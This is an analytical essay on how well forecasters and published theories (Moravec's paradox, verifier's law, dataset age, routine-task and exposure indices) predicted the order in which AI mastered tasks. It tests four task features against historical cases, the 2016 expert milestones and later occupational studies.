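The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023 with similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

Forecasters who already expected rapid progress have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. At the start of 2025, they forecast that year's best scores on difficult mathematics problems almost exactly, overestimated AI's ability to fix software, and underestimated its ability to find security holes. They also forecast half the revenue that the leading companies actually earned.

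The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the set was so small that this meant solving only five problems.

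The same panel also forecast METR's measure of the longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Median answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Finding security holes, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
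| Longest software task, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey opened on 20 April, when the figure was 1.5 hours. METR announced the new result before the survey closed, so the experts' forecast for the whole year nearly came true within three weeks.

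*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

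## Published rules for which tasks machines master first

Unlike a forecast about a single task, a rule about which kinds of task machines master first should apply to any task. People have published at least seven such rules since 1972, most of them based on a few examples. In 2026 a critic argued that nobody had tested the most famous one, Moravec's paradox.

### Dreyfus's four areas

Dreyfus ended his 1972 book with a table that sorted intelligent activity into four areas. This is a shortened version:

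| | I. Associative | II. Simple formal | III. Complex formal | IV. Nonformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | chains of country names | nim, tic-tac-toe | chess, Go | riddles |
| Language and proof | word-by-word translation | theorems with a mechanical proof method | theorems without one | translating natural language |
| Patterns | rigid | a typed page | complex patterns in noise | varied and distorted patterns |
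| How people learn it | repetition, or by instinct | rules | rules and practice | examples |
| Type of program | lists and templates | algorithm | search with shortcuts | none |

Dreyfus divided tasks into four areas. In the first, meaning and context don't matter. In the second, explicit rules cover everything, and a program can work through them. The third, which includes chess and Go, also has explicit rules, but the possibilities multiply too fast to check, so a program needs shortcuts. In the fourth, any fact might matter. Dreyfus expected computers to handle the first two areas and part of the third, and called the fourth "totally intractable".

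One of his examples was a knife, which can suggest a meal, an operation or a fight depending on the setting. A program has to recognise the setting from other facts, but what those facts mean depends on a wider setting, and so on without end.

Dreyfus cited a pattern of failures as evidence. Nobody had written a champion-level chess program or a good translation program, and researchers had abandoned the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had meant to work on many kinds of problem. A program had helped to solve an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, but a mathematician had guided it.

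In a 1974 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus also compared two MIT projects. Terry Winograd's program could discuss a display of blocks and pyramids, where few facts matter. Eugene Charniak's attempt to make a program understand an episode in a children's story had failed because the story involved owning, giving and wanting.

The table implies that machines would play chess and Go and prove theorems before they could translate well or recognise everyday objects. Dreyfus thought even this order was too encouraging, because it made the fourth area look like a more complex version of the third. He considered nonformal abilities more primitive than formal ones, since they come first in evolution and in childhood. This view is close to Moravec's paradox and predates Moravec's book by 16 years.

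In the same exchange, Dreyfus wrote that intelligence doesn't come in pieces, and that he had never claimed to prove machine intelligence impossible. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who had reviewed the book, apologized for not making that clear. But he said Dreyfus had given no convincing reason why a machine couldn't have a fragment of human intelligence. Most of Dreyfus's arguments concerned human culture, and Williams complained that Dreyfus had again ignored how they applied to animals, which also behave intelligently.

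A more damaging objection is that Dreyfus's table listed no kind of program for the fourth area, whose activities people learn from examples. He briefly considered a computer that learned as a child does, but said the question was beyond the psychology and computing of the time. Programs that learn from examples later did much of what he had placed in the fourth area. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he treated the debate as over and called the book "a view of a bygone period of history". He was thinking of programs made of rules and facts, and he was largely right about those.

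### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test at an adult level, but "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

As evidence from his own field, Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Pure reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 his university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while even the best robot for moving the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

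Moravec also put numbers on the difference. He thought an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The last figure depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power, which Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains in three steps:

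1. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion.

The third step assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina. In 1991 he had multiplied by 10,000 and got a total one-tenth as large.

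Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder for computers than abstract reasoning. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that advancing computer performance was flooding. Arithmetic and memorization were already under water, and the flood had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to be covered last, within about fifty years.

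Moravec was too optimistic about the tasks he considered hardest. In 1991 he predicted that robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) wrote that his forecasts had held up well, with the big exception of household robots.

His 1998 article also contains evidence for a rival explanation. Chess may have come long before robot vision partly because humans did not evolve to play it, but chess programs also had far more computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers available to most AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions a second. Chess was the main exception, because companies such as IBM and AT&T lent their best machines for the publicity. By his figures, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running three trillion instructions a second, about 6,000 times the computing power of an ordinary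 AI program in 1998.

### Routine work and the three bottlenecks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people at tasks that follow explicit rules, whether mental or manual, but make people more productive at nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication.

They tested this on American employment. Where computer use grew, people did less routine work and more nonroutine mental work, even within the same industry, occupation or level of education. Their model explained about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks people did in jobs that kept the same name.

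That is much better evidence than a list of examples, but it concerns computers running programs that people had written by hand. Of the nine cases, perhaps only chess counts as routine, because Deep Blue followed a search procedure that its programmers had spelled out. The rule groups the other eight together without ordering them. Levy and Murnane's discussion of driving shows that they expected the boundary to move, but knowing that it moves isn't enough to predict which task will cross it next.

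Frey and Osborne tried in 2013 to say what would hold computers back. They named three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. A slide by Osborne gives three jobs for each one, in order of how much of the ability they need:

| Bottleneck | Little | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | telemarketer | boilermaker | surgeon |
| Creativity | court clerk | biologist | fashion designer |
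| Social intelligence | dishwasher | event planner | public relations |

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to judge by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to relate those judgments to skills such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and to calculate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. This produced the famous estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk. The model extended the researchers' judgments to more jobs, but it could not show whether those judgments were right.

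In Frey and Osborne's ranking, low-paid and low-skilled work is automated first, and engineering, science and the arts are among the last. *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, which summarizes their study, also predicts that automated workers will reach warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes and offices, because homes and offices are less orderly.

The main objection to Frey and Osborne is that they treated creativity as a single obstacle. A program can learn to write short fiction from millions of examples, but a fashion designer's job includes much besides drawing clothes. AI reached skilled-human level in short prose in 2025, when home robots were still learning to fold laundry.

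### The age of the dataset

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that the pace of AI progress depends more on data than on new ideas. His Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, gives the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six well-known advances at the time of the advance.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
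| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet labels photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Mean | | 18 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused after publication until someone has the right data, which implies that machines first master the tasks with the best data. He thought that, with the right collections of text, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for long creative works, standardized exams and even the Turing test within a few years.

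Two of the rows are questionable. The speech row gives 1994, but computers didn't match ordinary professional transcribers of spontaneous speech until 2016, when the main recordings were more than ten years old. Using 15 years as the dataset's age in that row would raise the mean from 2.7 to 4.7 years. The Atari row counts a set of playable games as a dataset, though practice on games falls under simulability, not data availability.

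The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because all six are successes. A collection that researchers used for twenty years without a breakthrough, such as stock prices, never gets into the table. A fair test would take every large collection published in a given year and count how many led to a breakthrough within three years.

The timing is ambiguous too. A team that thinks it is close to success will gather a dataset to get there, as Google did for translation in the same year as its result. The dataset will then be new even if faster computers made success possible. Deep Blue's special chips were newer than its collection of games, so the same reasoning would make chips the limiting factor in chess.

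The idea has lasted anyway. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 essay, links four breakthroughs to four new sources of data. Neural networks for pictures learned from ImageNet, language models from the web, and chatbots from people's ratings. Reasoning models learned from programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers. A checker isn't strictly a dataset, because it contains no examples.

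The essay also cites more useful evidence from experiments that keep the data fixed and change the method. One team spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, and got roughly the same performance from the same data. This suggests that the data limited how good the model could get, but it doesn't show that the data determined when anyone could build it.

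### Erdil's version of the paradox

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, reworked the evolutionary argument by comparing the brain with AI systems. In this account, performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds a person lives by the age of 30. By 2024, leading AI systems already used more computing power than that, and far more data, so where they still did worse than people, the brain must have had better algorithms.

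The genome is far too small for evolution to have stored a person's skills in it directly. Erdil puts it at about 400 megabytes, against roughly 100 million megabytes for the brain's connections. Evolution could instead improve the brain's design and its way of learning, and it would have done so most for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Reasoning is too recent to have improved as much. Basic communication is old, but being good at it was little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it.

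According to Erdil, people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else. Long evolutionary pressure makes people nearly equal at a skill. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore takes a large gap between people who have trained equally long as a sign that machines will master the task early.

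The forecasts that follow cover a good deal of the economy:

| Task | Expected | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | early | recent skills and wide gaps, though good data are scarce |
| Software engineering | early | plentiful code |
| Novels, music and digital art | early | plentiful examples and wide gaps |
| Parts of senior management | early, as a tool for managers | very wide gaps, but data are scarce and people may have to keep the posts |
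| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | late | dexterity |

On this view, working in person does not by itself make a job hard to automate. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but Erdil thinks their work demands no complex perception or movement.

Erdil calls the picture speculative and treats the gap between people as one signal among many. The argument is close to circular in one step. It depends on evolution having kept improving old skills over a very long time, and part of Erdil's evidence for this is that AI does badly at some of them, which is what the argument is meant to explain. The equal-training condition is also hard to meet, since chess masters practise for decades and hardly anyone trains seriously at folding shirts. Language models could already write code and stories by December 2024, so those two forecasts partly described existing abilities.

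Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned the theory into scores. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations, from 0 to 2, on four factors:

- how much people differ in performance
- how much data exists
- how much the task relies on knowledge that people can't easily put into words
- how far the brain's algorithms are ahead

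Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The scores correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's, so jobs rated safer in 2013 tend to be rated more exposed in 2025.

Schaal suggests that the pattern of automation itself has changed. Each set of raters may also have repeated the common view of its time. The instructions to the AI models gave debugging software as an example of a task with plenty of data, which could have biased the results. One model rated jobs with "technician" in the title as far more exposed than the other two did. The scores show what Erdil's theory implies for each job, but only later events can test those implications.

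### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He added that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five conditions:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes seconds.
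- **Scale:** a checker can handle many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** a checker can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them.

A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. People can sometimes make answers easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key for a contest problem or a set of tests for a program.

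Wei argues that a neural network learns through many small corrections, and that quick, reliable feedback allows more corrections with more information in each. He gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, a task that meets all five conditions.

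The implied order starts with games, programming and contest mathematics, and ends with work that people judge slowly or disagree about, such as creative writing. Laundry also comes late because, although anyone can see whether a shirt is well folded, each attempt takes a robot a minute or more, so checking thousands of attempts needs many robots. Evaluation clarity combines Wei's conditions on agreement, speed and noise into one rating, and simulability covers much of his condition on scale.

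Wei's broadest evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting these conditions. Tasks that are hard to check therefore rarely have a benchmark, so nobody can use this record to compare them with tasks that are easy to check.

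NP-complete problems are a counterexample to any simple version of the law, because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but exact solutions will probably always be hard to find. Wei limits the law to tasks that are "possible to solve", which avoids this counterexample but makes the law harder to refute. Whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can say that the task may be impossible.

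How easy an answer is to check can also depend on the exact question. An expert can usually confirm a particular security flaw in a program once someone points it out, but confirming that the program has no flaws is far harder because the expert has to rule out every possible attack.

### Narayanan's four groups

Wei's problem with benchmarks has a close parallel in the oldest part of the debate. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox looks true because of which tasks AI researchers choose to talk about. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and rate how hard each one is for people and for AI. The tasks would fall into four groups:

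| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | measuring an image's brightness, tic-tac-toe | playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

Researchers like to work on soccer because people can play it, which shows that the task is possible, and on web search because it makes people more productive. They mostly ignore tasks that are either trivial or hopeless.

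An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each group, so that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss 20 tasks from each of the two interesting groups and two from each of the dull ones, 40 of the 44 tasks they discuss will fit the paradox.

Moravec's original statement compared reasoning with perception and movement and wasn't about all tasks, so leaving out stock prices doesn't refute it. It is also unclear how anyone would sample all tasks, because the number in each group depends on how finely one divides them. Measuring brightness and recognising a friend in a crowd could be two tasks or two parts of one called "seeing". But measuring brightness is trivial for a computer, so perception is too broad a category.

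Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec praised STRIPS, a 1970s program that planned the steps for tasks such as stacking blocks, as an example of machine reasoning. Such programs worked only in small, closed worlds with complete rules. But reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox usually list as hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that reasoning may not be a separate skill, because people's reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years.

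He suggests more ordinary limits. A program can't write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate verdict on each, as it can with chess games. Its medical reasoning can't go far beyond what medicine knows. The first limit is essentially Wei's, and the second is a shortage of data.

Recognising objects was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until computers learned to do it in the years after 2012, mostly with ideas that already existed when Moravec published his book. Narayanan believes that researchers who expect robotics to stay hard could be surprised in the same way.

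## Testing the features against the cases and the forecasts

None of the four features puts the nine cases in close to the right order. Data availability does better than the experts' forecasts on the 2016 milestones, though most of its lead comes from the one about laundry. Both results depend on one author's ratings and on very few separate events, so it matters how much the counts shift when a rating or a date changes.

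### The nine cases in one table

The tasks appear in the order AI mastered them. If a cell has two ratings, the first is for the year of the claim.

| Task | Claim | Mastered | Data | Simulability | Evaluation | Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1972 | 1997 | 0, then 1 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 0 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2007 | 2015 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 1 |
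| Go | 1997 | 2016 | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 0 |
| Driving | 2004 | 2023 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| Translation | 1960 | 2025 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 0 |
| Conversation | 1637 | 2025 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 0 |
| Poems, songs and novels | 1843 | 2025 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Mathematical proof | 1989 | 2026 | 0, then 2 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 0 |
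| Folding laundry | 2013 | not yet | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 2 |

Translation, conversation and creative writing are all dated 2025, so the three pairs among them have no correct order, which leaves 33 of the 36 pairs. Each cell below gives the number of pairs ordered correctly, ordered incorrectly and tied.

| Feature | Ratings at the claim | Ratings before arrival | At the claim, no laundry | Before arrival, no laundry |
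|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability | 12 / 2 / 19 | 7 / 11 / 15 | 10 / 2 / 13 | 1 / 11 / 13 |
| Simulability | 14 / 6 / 13 | 13 / 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 / 8 | 10 / 9 / 6 |
| Evaluation clarity | 18 / 6 / 9 | 14 / 7 / 12 | 16 / 1 / 8 | 11 / 6 / 8 |
| Embodiment | 11 / 9 / 13 | 11 / 9 / 13 | 3 / 9 / 13 | 3 / 9 / 13 |

Evaluation clarity scores best, but 13 of its 18 right answers at the claim only place chess and Go before everything else. Five of its six errors involve laundry, because people could always tell whether a shirt was well folded, but that did not help robots fold one.

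Embodiment's success as a predictor depends almost entirely on laundry. Without that task, the feature gets three pairs right and nine wrong, because computers learned to name photographs and drive cars, which both involve sensing, before they could translate or converse as well as people.

All eleven of data availability's errors in the later ratings involve chess or Go, which had only thousands of recorded games and still came before tasks with millions of examples. Programs made up for the missing games with search in chess and self-play in Go. That suggests a combined rule that a task comes early if it has either plentiful data or an exact simulator. In the later ratings, every task except laundry meets that condition, so the rule gets eight pairs right and none wrong, but it ties the other 25. It also deserves little trust, because it was devised after the order of the tasks was known.

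Changing one doubtful date usually makes little difference. If translation is dated to 2018, when machines matched people on single sentences, no feature gains or loses more than one right or wrong answer. The date for driving matters more, because under the stricter standard that includes freeways and snow, driving would tie with laundry for last. Embodiment would then go from 11 right and 9 wrong to 14 right and 5 wrong, while the other features would again change by at most one.

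### Data grows and the other features mostly stay put

Embodiment is the same in both sets of ratings for all nine tasks. Simulability rose by one step for five of them. Data availability rose for eight, and for five of those it went from almost nothing to millions of examples.

A forecaster could therefore judge embodiment from the task itself, and simulability almost as directly. In 1972 anyone could see that a computer can hold the rules of chess exactly and that folding a shirt takes hands. Forecasting from data required guessing what people would later record. Bar-Hillel knew in 1960 what it cost to retype Russian sentences, but he could hardly have known that people would put most of their writing into computers for other reasons. Levy and Murnane likewise wrote before there were fleets of cars with laser sensors.

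The later ratings for data explain little about the order in which AI mastered the tasks, because six of the nine tasks have the maximum rating. After 2016, data explains only why laundry came last. In hindsight, data looks like the cause of every success because nearly every task that AI has mastered had plenty of it by then.

The ratings at the time of each claim have a different flaw because they compare tasks in different years, such as 1637 and 2013. The data feature's 12 correct predictions all come from Go and photographs, the only two tasks that scored above 0 for data at the time of the claim. Both claims were made after 1995, when far more material was in digital form. The 2016 milestones avoid this problem because every rating is for the same year. They also required less foresight, since the internet in 2016 already held millions of questions, answers and programs.

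### The 32 milestones as they looked in 2016

The milestones fall into six groups. Every milestone in a group gets the same four ratings, which loses detail but leaves less room to adjust ratings to fit a known result. The pictures group covers grouping unfamiliar images, recognising an object from one photograph and filming a scene from a new angle. The language and code group includes sorting long lists and explaining moves in a game. The mathematics group includes working out the laws of a virtual world. The expert forecasts are group medians of the figures Levermore lists.

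| Group | Experts' median wait | Data | Simulability | Evaluation | Embodiment | Reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games (7) | 5 years | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2, with 5 doubtful |
| Pictures (3) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, with 1 doubtful |
| Language and code (13) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8, with 5 doubtful |
| Physical (3) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, with 1 doubtful |
| Creative (3) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, with 2 doubtful |
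| Mathematics (3) | 35 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, with 2 doubtful |

The experts expected games first and mathematics last, with many ties in between. Among the 16 milestones with a settled verdict, 61 pairs have a clear order, and each feature can be compared with the experts on those same pairs. The last column adds the five doubtful games and assumes that AI has not mastered them.

| Predictor | 61 settled pairs | Without laundry (47) | With five games not reached (131) |
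|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median forecasts | 28 / 18 / 15 | 24 / 8 / 15 | 43 / 61 / 27 |
| Data availability | 33 / 6 / 22 | 20 / 6 / 21 | 83 / 11 / 37 |
| Simulability | 12 / 28 / 21 | 10 / 18 / 19 | 12 / 88 / 31 |
| Evaluation clarity | 22 / 0 / 39 | 20 / 0 / 27 | 22 / 60 / 49 |
| Embodiment | 24 / 7 / 30 | 11 / 7 / 29 | 24 / 22 / 85 |

Data availability predicts the settled pairs better than the experts did, with a third as many errors. Without laundry, the two do about equally well, with the experts getting four more pairs right and two more wrong. So the experts made one large mistake about robots and a few smaller ones, rather than misjudging AI in general.

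Evaluation clarity never predicts the wrong order for a pair of tasks whose order is settled, but it gives both tasks the same score in almost two thirds of those pairs. Simulability does much worse than guessing, because AI learned to answer questions early even though nobody could simulate a good answer.

Data's large lead in the last column depends heavily on how games are scored. They score 1 for data, which suits Angry Birds better than poker, where online sites had logged millions of hands. If games scored 2, data's result in that column would drop from 83 right and 11 wrong to 35 right and 12 wrong. It would still be well ahead of the experts, but mostly because it would often make no prediction.

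### Laundry against the Putnam

The experts expected robots to fold laundry long before AI could match the best Putnam entrants, but the contest came first. Rated on its own for 2016, laundry scores 0 for data, 0 for simulability, 1 for evaluation clarity and 2 for embodiment. The Putnam scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on the same features. Three of the features correctly predict that the contest would come first, and evaluation clarity ties. If Lean's library had been large enough in 2016 to state most contest problems, evaluation clarity would have predicted the correct order too.

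The features may get more credit here than they deserve. A forecaster in 2016 who rated the Putnam ahead of laundry would have been thinking of past contest solutions, but the models that eventually won had also learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text, which almost nobody in 2016 expected to help with mathematics. The ratings also don't predict that the Putnam would take nine years instead of three or thirty.

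### Angry Birds against open questions

In Angry Birds, a player fires birds from a slingshot at towers of blocks to destroy the pigs inside. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of three years for AI to play new levels better than the best people, and 9.8 years for it to answer open-ended factual questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave starts. In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI could answer the questions but could not win at Angry Birds.

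So the experts predicted the wrong order, and so would two of the features. A video game runs on a computer and displays a score, so it should be easier to practise and judge than an open question, which has no simulator and no single right answer. Embodiment doesn't distinguish the two tasks. Only data predicts the right order, because the web had many answers to such questions and few usable records of expert slingshot play.

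The simulability rating for Angry Birds is probably too high. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that programs in the game's annual AI contest received only screenshots and had no access to its internal physics. Unlike a chess program, which knows exactly what position each move leads to, they had to guess how a tower would fall. A rating of 1 would be fairer, though still generous.

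The small number of people trying may not be the only reason games lagged. The Angry Birds contest, for example, had run every year since 2012 alongside major AI conferences. In 2017 the best human entrant, Sebastian Rudolph, was still ahead of the machines, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the organisers as saying that no program built on deep learning (many-layered neural networks) had reached their semi-finals, and that even the best programs were not close to good human players. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that no program from the contest scored above 14 on a test with 75 kinds of Angry Birds puzzle, where random play scores 0 and the average person scores 100.

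But contest entrants do not have DeepMind's budget, and no laboratory that does seems to have made a serious attempt. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested general models that read both text and images on 34 levels from the game's first chapter, so researchers still considered it a worthwhile test nine years after the survey. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports Julian Togelius's finding that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model. That is evidence that AI has not reached two of the other doubtful milestones, which limit practice to ten or twenty minutes.

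The most likely answer is that Angry Birds was harder than the experts thought and also that no strong team cared about it.

### Thousands of work tasks

Nine cases and 32 milestones are small samples that people chose partly because they were interesting. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT FutureTech, instead starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. It examines whether AI progress resembles a wave, which abruptly covers a narrow band of tasks, or a tide, which lifts performance on most tasks at once.

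Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. For each task they wrote up to two realistic examples and had five of 41 models attempt each example. Workers with experience of the job then scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The first version, released in March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. By July the study had 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations.

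The test of wave against tide is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With p as the chance of success and T as the time a person needs, they fitted a curve of this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀ T

β is the slope of success against task length. When it is strongly negative, models do nearly all the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, so a small improvement suddenly brings many tasks within reach. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27 in July, close to the −0.31 they had found in March with less than a third as many evaluations. At −0.27, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on a task would succeed about 53% of the time on one ten times as long. For the software and research tasks that METR uses, β is −1.08, and the success rate would drop from 60% to 34%.

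Success rates on text tasks also rose with newer models, by about the same amount at every task length. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%.

The types of work differ less than one might expect. These are five of the study's 22 job families:

| Job family | Accepted without edits | Average time for a person |
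|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

The gap between the best and worst families is 19 percentage points, or about two years of progress at the study's rate of 8 to 10 points a year. The order in which AI masters text tasks may therefore not matter much, because a task that looks hard this year is only slightly behind the others.

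Computer and mathematical work doesn't fit the features well. It has plentiful data and often has answers that a program can check, yet the study's models scored below average on it. Its longer tasks explain only part of that, since performance fell only slightly with task length. AI can still do much better on software tasks with clear checks when developers build systems that use those checks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes that point about very large programming jobs. The study's models had no such help, and they had to answer in at most 700 words without opening files or running code.

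The high score for repair work covers only the parts of the job that involve text, and the study left out purely physical tasks. The study therefore can't test embodiment and has little bearing on simulability. The choice of tasks also favored AI, because the study used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where a language model seemed useless. A study that began with every task on the list would find a much bigger divide, between text work and manual work.

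### What happened to the older exposure indices

For more than ten years, economists have scored whole occupations with exposure indices, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could take over. Several studies have now checked the older indices against newer evidence.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of computerization with scores for how well Microsoft's Copilot handled each occupation's activities. Other researchers had derived the scores from 200,000 conversations with the chatbot. The comparison includes only occupations from the top and bottom of the Copilot ranking. Of the 36 that Frey and Osborne had given a probability of at least 70%, 15 were at the top and 21 were at the bottom.

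| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot score |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Frey and Osborne were right about telemarketers and proofreaders. They expected masonry and roofing to be automated too, because much of that work looks repetitive, but a chatbot can't do physical work. Their forecast covered machines of every kind, though, and a low Copilot score doesn't show that a robot can't lay a roof. As discussed in an earlier section, there is little sign that one can.

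Newer indices tend to agree with each other and disagree with the old ones. Schaal found that his index had a correlation of 0.72 with a 2024 index in which GPT-4 and people had rated the same list of tasks, but that two older indices, one built from patents and the other from AI test results, had a correlation of only 0.31 with each other. Part of the 0.72 may arise because language models supplied ratings for both indices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compared five measures and found that their average rises with wages, at a correlation of 0.30, whereas Frey and Osborne had expected low-paid work to be automated first. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) likewise reports that the pattern of which kinds of work are exposed reversed over about a decade.

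Even the newer indices are of doubtful validity. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that different methods often reached contradictory conclusions, and argues that researchers must show that an index is valid. The index in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) did help predict which of 5,762 workers used AI, but it partly measured computer work in general.

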